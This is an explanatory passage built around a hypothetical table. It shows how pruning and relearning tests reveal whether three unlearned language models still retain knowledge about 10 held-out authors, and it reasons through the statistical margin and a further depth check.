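Suppose developers use three different methods to unlearn 20 authors from the same original model, producing three unlearned models. They prune a fifth of the weights in one copy of each unlearned model and fine-tune another copy on 10 of the 20 authors. The table shows the share of 200 free-form questions about the other 10 authors that each model answers correctly. Utility hardly changes in any of the tests.

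| Model | Undisturbed | After pruning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 86% | 91% |
| Retrained | 5% | 5% | 7% |
| Model A | 6% | 62% | 85% |
| Model B | 5% | 6% | 58% |
| Model C | 5% | 5% | 8% |

**Model A** fails the pruning test. It answers 62% of the questions after pruning, while the pruned retrained model answers only 5%, so guessing can't explain the result. Pruning can't have supplied the facts either, so most of them must have been in model A's weights. The developer can reject the unlearning without waiting for the relearning result. Relearning also brings back many of the answers that the pruned model A gets wrong, so the remaining 38% isn't evidence of partial forgetting.

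Model B passes the pruning test, so a user who prunes a fifth of its weights to save memory won't bring the answers back by accident. But the model fails the relearning test. The fine-tuning material contained nothing about the tested authors and improved the retrained model by only two points. So most of the knowledge had survived in model B, and pruning a fifth of the weights had failed to reveal it.

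**Model C** passes both tests. The developer may conclude that it withstands this amount of pruning and this kind of fine-tuning, but not that the knowledge is gone. After relearning, it scores one point higher than the retrained model. The margin of error on that difference would be about five points if the 200 questions were independent. It is probably wider, because the questions concern only 10 authors. If the model had retained half of the information about one author, the test could easily miss it.

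Longer fine-tuning, other fine-tuning texts or other pruning levels could still bring answers back from model C, so its depth score would be a useful further check. A score near 1 would make surviving knowledge less likely, but a score of 0.3 would outweigh the two tests it passed, because the original model could still be used to recover most of the forgotten facts from model C's activations.
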